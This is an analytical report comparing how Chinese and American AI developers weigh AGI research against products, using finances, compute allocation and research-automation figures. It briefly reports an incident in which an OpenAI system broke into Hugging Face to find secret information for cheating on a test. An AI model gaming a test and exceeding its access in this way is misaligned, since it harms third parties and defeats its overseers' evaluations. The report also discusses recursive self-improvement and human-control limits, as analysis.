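The founders of all three start-ups say they are pursuing AGI, which is easy to say. Zhipu helped organise the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, where Moonshot's founder and researchers from Alibaba and Tencent also spoke (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Zhipu had just listed in Hong Kong (Geopolitechs, *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, 2026). An event like this attracts researchers and pleases investors whether or not the host would give up revenue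 to pursue AGI.

Moonshot has the strongest record of the three because it used scarce chips on the very large Kimi K3 and gave the model away. Like DeepSeek, it has kept returning to larger and more general models. But Moonshot sells subscriptions and access to its models, and it is not known to have made any choice comparable to Liang's refusal to pursue consumer users. Investors valued it at $30 billion in June, and TechNode reported in July that it planned one last funding round at $50 billion before going public. Its conduct is consistent with what its founder says, but also with a plan to sell the best open model in China.

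Zhipu too has trained a model with trillions of parameters, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, now also has to explain the company to shareholders. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* summarises his conversation with the founder of Xueqiu, a website for investors, about the evolution of AI, the limits of its applications and Zhipu's business model. Asked whether computing power, data or algorithms was the main bottleneck, Zhang said the answer had changed over the years, and recalled that many people once expected better algorithms to lead straight to AGI. Zhipu's stock market value was $95 billion in June, well above DeepSeek's valuation of about $59 billion, so its stated ambitions have not put investors off. Zhipu does both research and business, and its record doesn't show which it would give up if it had to choose.

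MiniMax is hard to judge for a different reason. It has put much of its effort into models that generate video and sound as well as text. By Liang's theory of AGI, this work is a detour. He regards handling images and sound as something products need, and he pointed out that after OpenAI showed its Sora model, small companies rushed into video generation and later dropped it. But researchers who think intelligence has to develop from sight and sound as well as language would count the same work as AGI research. MiniMax's video models could therefore be evidence for or against its founder's claim, depending on an unsettled scientific question.

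### Baidu, 01.AI and the newcomers

Robin Li, who runs Baidu, is the most prominent Chinese sceptic about AGI arriving soon. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024 he said AGI was more than ten years away, and later that year he urged Chinese companies to stop competing over models and work on applications. Baidu's conduct matches his words. It still trains its Ernie models, but it has also built AI into its search engine and runs a large fleet of driverless taxis. Baidu had the money and engineers to bet on AGI, so Li's doubt looks more like a real preference than it would coming from a start-up that had run out of money. His doubt also suits Baidu's interests, because the search company had lost its early lead in chatbots.

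01.AI is a clear case of a Chinese developer that moved into deployment because it lacked money. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, founded it in 2023 to build large models. In early 2025 he said that it would stop training the very largest ones, which only big companies could afford, and it turned to business software that runs on models such as DeepSeek's. Its products since then don't show what Lee would do with more money.

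Liang expects more retreats of this kind, because he thinks China needs only three or four companies that train foundation models. In 2026, however, new companies were still joining. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, compares the game maker miHoYo, the phone and car company Xiaomi, and the food delivery company Meituan to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building their own language models from scratch. Meituan published a model called LongCat-2.0 in July. Its founder, Wang Xing, calls AI a question that the company has to answer, which sounds more like fear of being left behind than a wish to build AGI. Liang thinks these companies expect high profits from foundation models and will be disappointed. Since even a food delivery company trains foundation models, training one is not much evidence that a developer wants AGI.

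### The companies compared

Of the Chinese developers, DeepSeek acts most consistently with a stated aim of AGI, though less so than it did before 2026. Baidu and Tencent also act roughly as their leaders talk, but their leaders never promised to put AGI first. Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu combine frontier research with deployment, and only Alibaba has shown much sign of which it puts first. The records of MiniMax and 01.AI are not enough to judge what they would prefer.

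| Company | Stated aim | Main conduct | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI as the only main line | Passed up a consumer super-app; took patient money, mostly without votes; now has fast-growing sales and plans to list | AGI comes first, but business matters more than before |
| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence | Sells cloud computing, chips and agents; publishes Qwen models | Does both, with the cloud business probably first |
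| ByteDance | Long-term AGI research, with few public claims | Funds the Seed research unit and the Doubao assistant; spends more than its Chinese rivals | Does both; the order is unknown |
| Tencent | Strong models, without hurry | Builds AI into its own services; hired a leading researcher; invests in DeepSeek | Deployment first, with a stake in somebody else's AGI research |
| Moonshot | AGI, as its name implies | Trains and publishes very large models; sells subscriptions and access | Does both, with a strong research record |
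| Zhipu | AGI since its founding | Trains very large models; answers to public shareholders | Does both; the order is unknown |
| MiniMax | AGI | Makes text, video and sound models | Can't be judged without knowing which research leads to AGI |
| Baidu | Applications, with AGI at least a decade away | Puts AI into search and driverless taxis; still trains Ernie | Deployment first, as stated |
| 01.AI | At first, large general models | Stopped training the largest models; sells business software | Retreated for lack of money; its preference is unknown |

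## What American developers say and what they do

The leading American developers usually have the resources to train a new model and launch several products in the same month, so doing both is weak evidence of which they prioritise. The best evidence comes from times when they ran short of chips or staff, and from products they held back.

### OpenAI's mission and its businesses

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision on deep learning, the technique behind today's models, and on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. OpenAI believes it has already reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that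 would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI has also entered several businesses that Liang Wenfeng kept DeepSeek out of. It has built a huge consumer app and a video generator. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort in 2024, but in early 2026 the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In 2025 it agreed to pay about $6.5 billion in shares for io, a start-up that the former Apple designer Jony Ive had co-founded to make AI devices.

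OpenAI's leaders see no conflict here. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a company "built to turn this research progress into broad benefit" for people and organisations. OpenAI, which made the best-known chatbot, remarked in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search". Someone could sincerely believe that products spread the benefits of AGI and still have to choose between products and research when chips are scarce.

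### When OpenAI had to choose

When ChatGPT's new image generator became very popular in March 2025, OpenAI took computing power away from research to keep up with demand, according to its president, Greg Brockman. He said the decision was painful.

In early December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had drawn wide praise, Altman declared a "code red". According to press accounts of his memo, OpenAI would concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and would postpone advertising, agents for shopping and health, and an assistant called Pulse. Altman encouraged employees to transfer temporarily to the ChatGPT effort. The best-documented delays were to other products, including advertising, which shows that Altman ranked the quality of ChatGPT above new ways of earning from it. The Wall Street Journal interpreted the code red as siding with consumer products in an internal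 dispute over long-term research, but it is weaker evidence of how he ranked ChatGPT against research.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". However, some of the computing power the team did not get may have gone to training more capable models, which is also frontier research, rather than to products.

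In normal times, OpenAI seems to have spent more on computing for research than for answering users. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of the company's computing spending in 2024 went to research, experiments and training. The number of users has grown a great deal since then, so the balance may have changed.

In an accident in July 2026, one of OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for secret information that would help it cheat on a test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The pause was costly because it delayed models the company intended to sell. It also freed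 research chips, though some other research continued.

On August 7, early evidence that the Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Over the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, OpenAI reported in September. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

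The chips stayed in research, although OpenAI had plenty of paying customers who could have used them. Moving the chips to customers for only a week may not have been worth the trouble. Still, the episode suggests that OpenAI's researchers have a share of computing power that doesn't automatically go to ChatGPT.

### How much of its own research OpenAI has automated

OpenAI's September report also covers how much its researchers use coding agents. At the start of the year, the median researcher used them modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Together, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans.

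A follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 for each such researcher, though running the agents costs OpenAI less than it charges customers. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The agents' success is uneven. They completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen adds that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference.

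OpenAI made these measurements itself while preparing for a possible stock market listing, so it had a reason to impress people. But it also published less flattering results. In the September data, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than the individual measures suggested.

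The reports are good evidence that automating research is a real programme with a large budget. But a company that only wanted to sell subscriptions might spend as much if it expected faster research to improve its products soon enough.

### Anthropic's purpose and its prospectus

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. This wording doesn't mention AGI, and it would allow Anthropic to develop AI slowly.

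Control of the company is also unusual. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the directors, while the founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Like Liang's terms for DeepSeek, these rules let the founders put something ahead of profit, but they aren't evidence that the founders do.

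Mowshowitz also reports that "closing the loop" is the core business plan in the prospectus, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do so. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the phrase refers to a future stage, more commonly called recursive self-improvement, in which agents can build and train models themselves, so that Claude could continuously improve Claude. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the probability that a model would train its successor entirely by itself before 2029 at more than 60%.

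Anthropic's filing supports much of this reading. The company told investors that its models produce a large and rising share of its code and "increasingly perform our research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In a November amendment, it added that it might soon reach its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, though no existing model had done so.

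Anthropic tells investors that AI will do more and more of the research, but it also sets a limit in the same amendment. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company doesn't intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering a change to its safety policy to guarantee human control.

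A prospectus is stronger evidence than a speech because investors can sue over false statements, but it is also a sales document. IT之家 notes that sceptics may dismiss the talk of self-improving models as publicity, and a company that expects such models can ask for a higher share price. Anthropic's founders also made a moral case to investors. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that they wrote that they had founded the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

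Anthropic's products are fairly consistent with an emphasis on research. It sells mainly to businesses and programmers, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited its lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers. In early 2026, Anthropic promised to keep advertisements out of Claude. This promise was easy to make because its customers already paid, and selling to businesses made commercial sense regardless of any emphasis on research.

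According to Scientific American, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public in the spring of 2026 because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own staff were already using it. In March, 130 employees on its research teams estimated how much more they produced with the preview version than without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. For a time, its researchers had a model that most customers couldn't buy. The stated reason was safety, and nothing suggests that the company held Mythos back to get ahead in research, but a company that put sales first would have been under great pressure to release it.

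### Anthropic's call for a slowdown

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

His position changed over the year. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It rejected pausing alone, arguing that this would change who was in front without giving society the wider debate it needed. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had by then loosened its safety policy, which now committed it to matching its rivals' safety efforts and constrained it much less.

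In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools that a slowdown would need. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its September report at about the same time as an essay in which Pachocki said he hoped the industry would slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

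A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. He was worried that since the summer AI had been advancing drastically faster. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) describes his three proposals:

- All frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic said it would do this by itself, with desks, badges and laptops for the evaluators, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.
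- The American government would, if necessary, exempt companies from competition law so that they could agree on safety standards.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies didn't speed up while American ones slowed down.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

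Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, about eight weeks after the first essay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the company has also committed to spending $895 billion on computing. A commitment of that size suggests that Anthropic expects to keep expanding. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Rules that kept developers in their current order would benefit Anthropic as the leader.

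But a developer can want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone without being hypocritical. A fisherman can support a catch limit and go on fishing until there is one. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence" and that stopping would only let less careful people take their place. If Amodei believes this, the new models are consistent with his essays.

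Using outside evaluators is the only one of the three proposals that places a burden on Anthropic before others act, and that burden is modest. By refusing to pause unless others do, the company has put staying at the frontier ahead of slowing down. Its reason may be safety, profit or both, and its behaviour so far would be much the same in each case.

In January, Amodei argued against slowing down, assuming that authoritarian countries would continue at full speed. But to the extent that Chinese teams replicate American discoveries, as Yao Shunyu of Tencent described, an American slowdown would slow them too. They might still catch up, but would find it harder to move far ahead.

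### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with the aim of "solving intelligence", has often said that AGI could arrive around 2030. Google bought the lab in 2014. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. The combined lab has since supplied the Gemini models for Google's search engine, email, office software and phones. It also develops Gemini models for robots and has built a tutoring mode that leads students through a problem instead of giving them the answer.

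Google puts its models into search, phones, robots and schools. Many observers would call this a strategy of diffusion if a Chinese company did it, but with Google they tend to notice the AGI forecasts instead. Google has little reason to choose between AGI research and diffusion, because it can fund the research from advertising and already has billions of users to offer the results to.

Some of the work is ambiguous in the same way as MiniMax's video models. Hassabis thinks AGI will need to understand the physical world, so he can regard robotics and simulated environments as steps towards it. Liang has put both off.

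Google DeepMind has used AI to speed up its own work since at least 2025, when it announced AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based agent that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made one important calculation in Gemini 23% faster, but this cut the model's total training time by only 1%.

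In 2026 the laboratory gave two different accounts of how much AI was accelerating its research. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

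The accounts may be compatible. A steady rate of progress doesn't rule out help from AI, because progress might have slowed without it as the easy improvements ran out. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean any use of AI in building AI. The October account is better evidence of the overall pace, because it relied on measurements and was probably less exciting than a company promoting its models would have liked. Neither account shows whether Google DeepMind would prioritise AGI over Google's products.

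### Meta and Microsoft

Meta and Microsoft both announced superintelligence programmes in 2025, after years in which other laboratories had made most of the running.

Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, published a letter about "personal superintelligence", which would help people pursue their own goals. He contrasted it with a central system that automates all valuable work. Zuckerberg expected people to use this superintelligence through devices such as glasses, which Meta sells.

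In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. The next month it cut about 600 jobs from its AI units, including its older fundamental research laboratory, but spared the new group that trains its largest models. It evidently prioritised frontier models over open-ended science. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its superintelligence unit, and put it into its own assistant. It kept the model closed, unlike the Llama models it used to give away.

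The amount Meta spent on hiring is convincing evidence that it wanted a leading model. It is less convincing evidence that Meta wanted AGI, because its advertising business would also profit from better models, and Zuckerberg describes superintelligence mostly as a consumer product.

For years Microsoft had left the largest models to OpenAI, and their contract limited Microsoft's own work on AGI. A new agreement in October 2025 lifted the restriction. Days later Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft AI, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that stays under human control and works on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. In March 2026 Microsoft relieved him of responsibility for its Copilot assistant so he could concentrate on models.

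Microsoft's own models have been modest by comparison. It trained MAI-1-preview, the large language model it released in August 2025, on about 15,000 Nvidia chips, when the leading laboratories were using clusters of 100,000 or more. Its other early releases generated speech and images or transcribed recordings, which are useful in office software. Given its capital expenditure, Microsoft could afford a much larger training run, but access to OpenAI's models has reduced its need to compete with OpenAI at the frontier. Tencent's stake in DeepSeek plays a similar role, though Tencent has invested far less.

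### Coding tools serve both aims

Programming is probably the most successful business use of generative AI so far. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic, estimated that coding tools accounted for more than half of companies' 2025 spending on AI for particular departments. If AI can also automate AI research, coding tools are the obvious way to do it, because much of the research consists of writing, running and debugging programs. A bank's programmer might use Claude Code to repair a payment system while a researcher at Anthropic uses it to repair a training run. Anthropic sells the same tool that it uses to build its next model, and that model then improves the tool.

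Anthropic's own staff adopted Claude Code quickly, according to the company's figures. Before the tool launched in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Boris Cherny, who built the first version as an internal tool, told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that the company had considered keeping it private as a competitive advantage. Anthropic sold it anyway, so the company must have thought that the revenue and feedback were worth more than exclusive use, or that rivals would soon have similar tools.

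How much coding tools speed up research is less certain than how well they sell. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Faster coding also speeds up only the coding part of a project. If coding took half the time and became eight times as fast, the whole project would take 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the original time, so it would go less than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it because people now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes.

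The tools are best at experiments with a clear goal. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how much room the program has for improvement, and doesn't mean that real training runs become 52 times as fast.

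Claude has also run a whole research project. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

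Judgement about what to try next is the hardest part to assess. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models for their own suggestions. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

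Even with these limits, the tools evidently serve both aims, so the launch of a coding tool can't show which one a company puts first. This applies to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and to DeepSeek's preference for coding agents. Advertisements in ChatGPT and a feed of AI videos are easier to interpret. They do little to automate research, so a company that launches them wants money or users, even if it plans to spend the money on AGI.

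How a company rations its coding tools is better evidence of its priorities than the fact that it launched them. A company that favours research could give its researchers a new model months before its customers, or cut customers' usage limits to keep enough chips for experiments. It could also train its agents for jobs that only an AI laboratory needs, such as monitoring training runs, which OpenAI's agents now do well. Anthropic's internal use of Mythos and OpenAI's spending on agents for its researchers both suggest that the companies favour research. Neither company publishes enough about its use of chips to show how far it would put research ahead of its customers.

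### The American companies compared

OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to the usual description of American laboratories racing towards AGI, and Microsoft is furthest from it. OpenAI and Anthropic also now each have a large business to protect.

| Company | Stated aim | Main conduct | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits humanity; an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Spends heavily on automating research; sells ChatGPT, advertising and business tools; has moved chips and staff to ChatGPT under pressure | Does both; research leads in the long-term plans, ChatGPT in some emergencies |
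| Anthropic | Responsible development of advanced AI | Sells mainly to businesses and programmers; automates its own research; asks for a slowdown but won't pause alone | Frontier research probably first, with products that support it |
| Google DeepMind | AGI, perhaps around 2030 | Supplies models for Google's products; works on robots, education and long-term research | Does both; the order is unknown |
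| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | Hired researchers at great expense; cut fundamental research; puts its models into its own apps | Wants frontier models, mainly for consumer products |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | Sells Copilot and cloud computing; started with fairly small models of its own; has relied on OpenAI for the largest | Deployment first, with a stake in OpenAI's research |

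## Whether applications pay for frontier research

Selling AI to banks and hospitals can be a step towards AGI if the sales pay for the research. But "applications pay for research" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Current sales cover the cost of research. Checking this takes a company's accounts, with the cost of serving customers kept apart from the cost of research.
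- Growing sales persuade investors to cover the cost. The best evidence would be contracts that tie funding to revenue, or investors who put in more when sales rise and hold back when they stall.
- People's use of the products yields data that improves the models. The cleanest test would compare two versions of a model, one trained with data from users and one without.

### Working out what customers pay for

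The coverage ratio is a company's revenue divided by its total costs in the same period. When the ratio is below 1, someone other than the customers pays part of those costs.

The ratio can't show how much of the research customers pay for. For example, two companies that each earn $100 million and spend $160 million would both have a ratio of 0.63. If one spends $60 million on answering customers, $20 million on overheads and $80 million on research, it has $20 million of revenue left for research, enough for a quarter of it. If the other spends only $10 million on answering customers, the same on overheads and $130 million on research, it has $70 million left, enough for more than half. Inference and training therefore have to be separated to work out how much of the research customers pay for.

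Timing also distorts the ratio, because a model costs money before it earns any. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion training a model, then earns $2 billion from it the following year while spending $5 billion on its successor. The laboratory makes a loss in both years, although the first model paid for itself. The first model's profit is reassuring only if the laboratory could stop training larger models without losing its customers to a rival.

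### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is private, and outsiders have only unconfirmed figures for 2025, which put its revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at about $34 billion. On those figures, its coverage ratio (revenue divided by costs) would be 0.38. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's sales at an annual rate of $13 billion in August 2025, which makes the revenue figure plausible. The cost figure is harder to check, and it doesn't separate research from other spending.

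Some of OpenAI's inference also served users who did not pay. According to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, The Information reported that about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid in 2025, and that answering the others cost $3.9 billion a year. That spending could be counted either as a cost of current sales or as advertising for future ones.

Anthropic had to publish accounts before it sold shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue was therefore 1.8 times computing and infrastructure spending, but this ratio leaves out staff and all other costs, so it doesn't show whether revenue covered total spending.

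Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic used most of its computing for research and development and less than a third to serve customers. Serving customers therefore took less than $3 billion of computing, under a fifth of revenue. Revenue covered that and all the research computing, and left $7.3 billion for everything else.

The third quarter was a little worse. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but computing costs rose faster, from 48% of revenue to 58%, reaching $9.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo reported, so its costs were about $17.6 billion and its coverage ratio was 0.97. About half of the computing came under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. If that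 half had been about 11% cheaper, Anthropic would have broken even.

The much larger losses in the headlines were mostly an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. When its shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss, although it paid no money out. *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the charge made up most of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs, but that can't be right, because the whole computing bill was well below revenue.

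Cash flow avoids this problem, and Mowshowitz notes that it was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half. But it still makes the company's finances look slightly better than they are, because Anthropic pays part of its wages in shares rather than cash. In the third quarter, shares made up $1.1 billion of its $1.7 billion in staff costs. Existing shareholders bear that cost, because each new share reduces the fraction of the company they own.

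Anthropic's customers therefore came close to paying for the whole company in 2026, including its research. In the first half of 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had revenue of $1.1 billion and spent about twice that on computing, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, so its coverage ratio was below 0.5. Investors funded the development of the models that customers now pay for. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, which suggests that Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion more than it had earned.

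It is much less certain whether sales will continue to cover research. Anthropic expects to incur about $448 billion of its computing and other commitments before the end of 2030, Rubio-Licht reports, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. In the third quarter its revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic must pay Microsoft, Google and Amazon a total of about $269 billion over the next seven to ten years even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to Zinner. But it can cancel its agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it would no longer cover the company's commitments, and Anthropic would have to spend the money it has raised or cut its research.

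### How developers divide their computing power

The split of Anthropic's computing bill is among the best evidence of any developer's priorities, because it comes from the company's prospectus. Anthropic spends more than twice as much on computing for research as on computing for its customers. It therefore cares about more than this year's sales, but it might be spending on research because it expects its next model to bring in far more revenue.

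DeepSeek seems to divide its computing power in much the same way. *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, a 2026 study by Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu that 张 summarises, estimates that more than 70% of it goes into training. This figure isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's, which is a share of money rather than computing power and comes from the company itself. DeepSeek also gives its models away, so other companies serve many of the people who want them on their own chips. This may help DeepSeek keep scarce chips for research.

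Companies that devote the same share of their computing budgets to research can still spend very different amounts on it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even if the two Chinese companies had spent nothing on serving customers, they would have had far less for research than Anthropic.

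Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate computing power. It also proposes measures of how much AI research AI systems do on their own and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic reported that in one week of July it used about 6% of its research computing power for safety work and about 12% for research led by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

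Another proposal for public disclosure followed in November. If all the leading developers published every quarter how they split their chips, outsiders could see whether research lost chips whenever a product became popular, as happened at OpenAI in March 2025. Figures for a single week can't show what a company protects when chips run short. Outsiders could also work out how much of each developer's research its customers paid for. The developers would have to agree on definitions, and Chinese companies would have to take part to allow a comparison with China.

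### What Chinese developers earn

Ho and Wu found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists the annual rates as $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. ByteDance earns $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Zhipu $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

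These figures are rough. Those for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover access to models and leave out much of their other income from AI. The research firm Rhodium Group puts DeepSeek's figure at only $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and were the first Chinese developers of their kind to publish their accounts. Both were losing more than $10 for every $1 of revenue, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). If those losses came entirely from ordinary spending, their coverage ratios would be below 0.1. But net losses can include accounting charges like Anthropic's, so the true ratios may have been higher.

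MiniMax's accounts for the first half of 2026 allow a better estimate. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 17.9%, and it spent 2.5 times its revenue on research and development, according to 虎嗅网's *Rhodium报告：中国模型用户端更便宜、ARR估值更贵* (2026). For every $100 of sales, MiniMax spent $82 on serving customers and $250 on research, so its coverage ratio was at most 0.30. The $18 left after serving customers paid for at most 7% of its research.

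| Company | Period | Coverage ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | 0.38 | unconfirmed revenue and costs |
| Anthropic | first half of 2025 | below 0.5 | revenue against computing costs alone |
| Anthropic | third quarter of 2026 | 0.97 | revenue and operating loss |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | before their 2026 listings | below 0.1, perhaps higher without accounting charges | revenue and losses |
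| MiniMax | first half of 2026 | at most 0.30 | gross margin and research spending |

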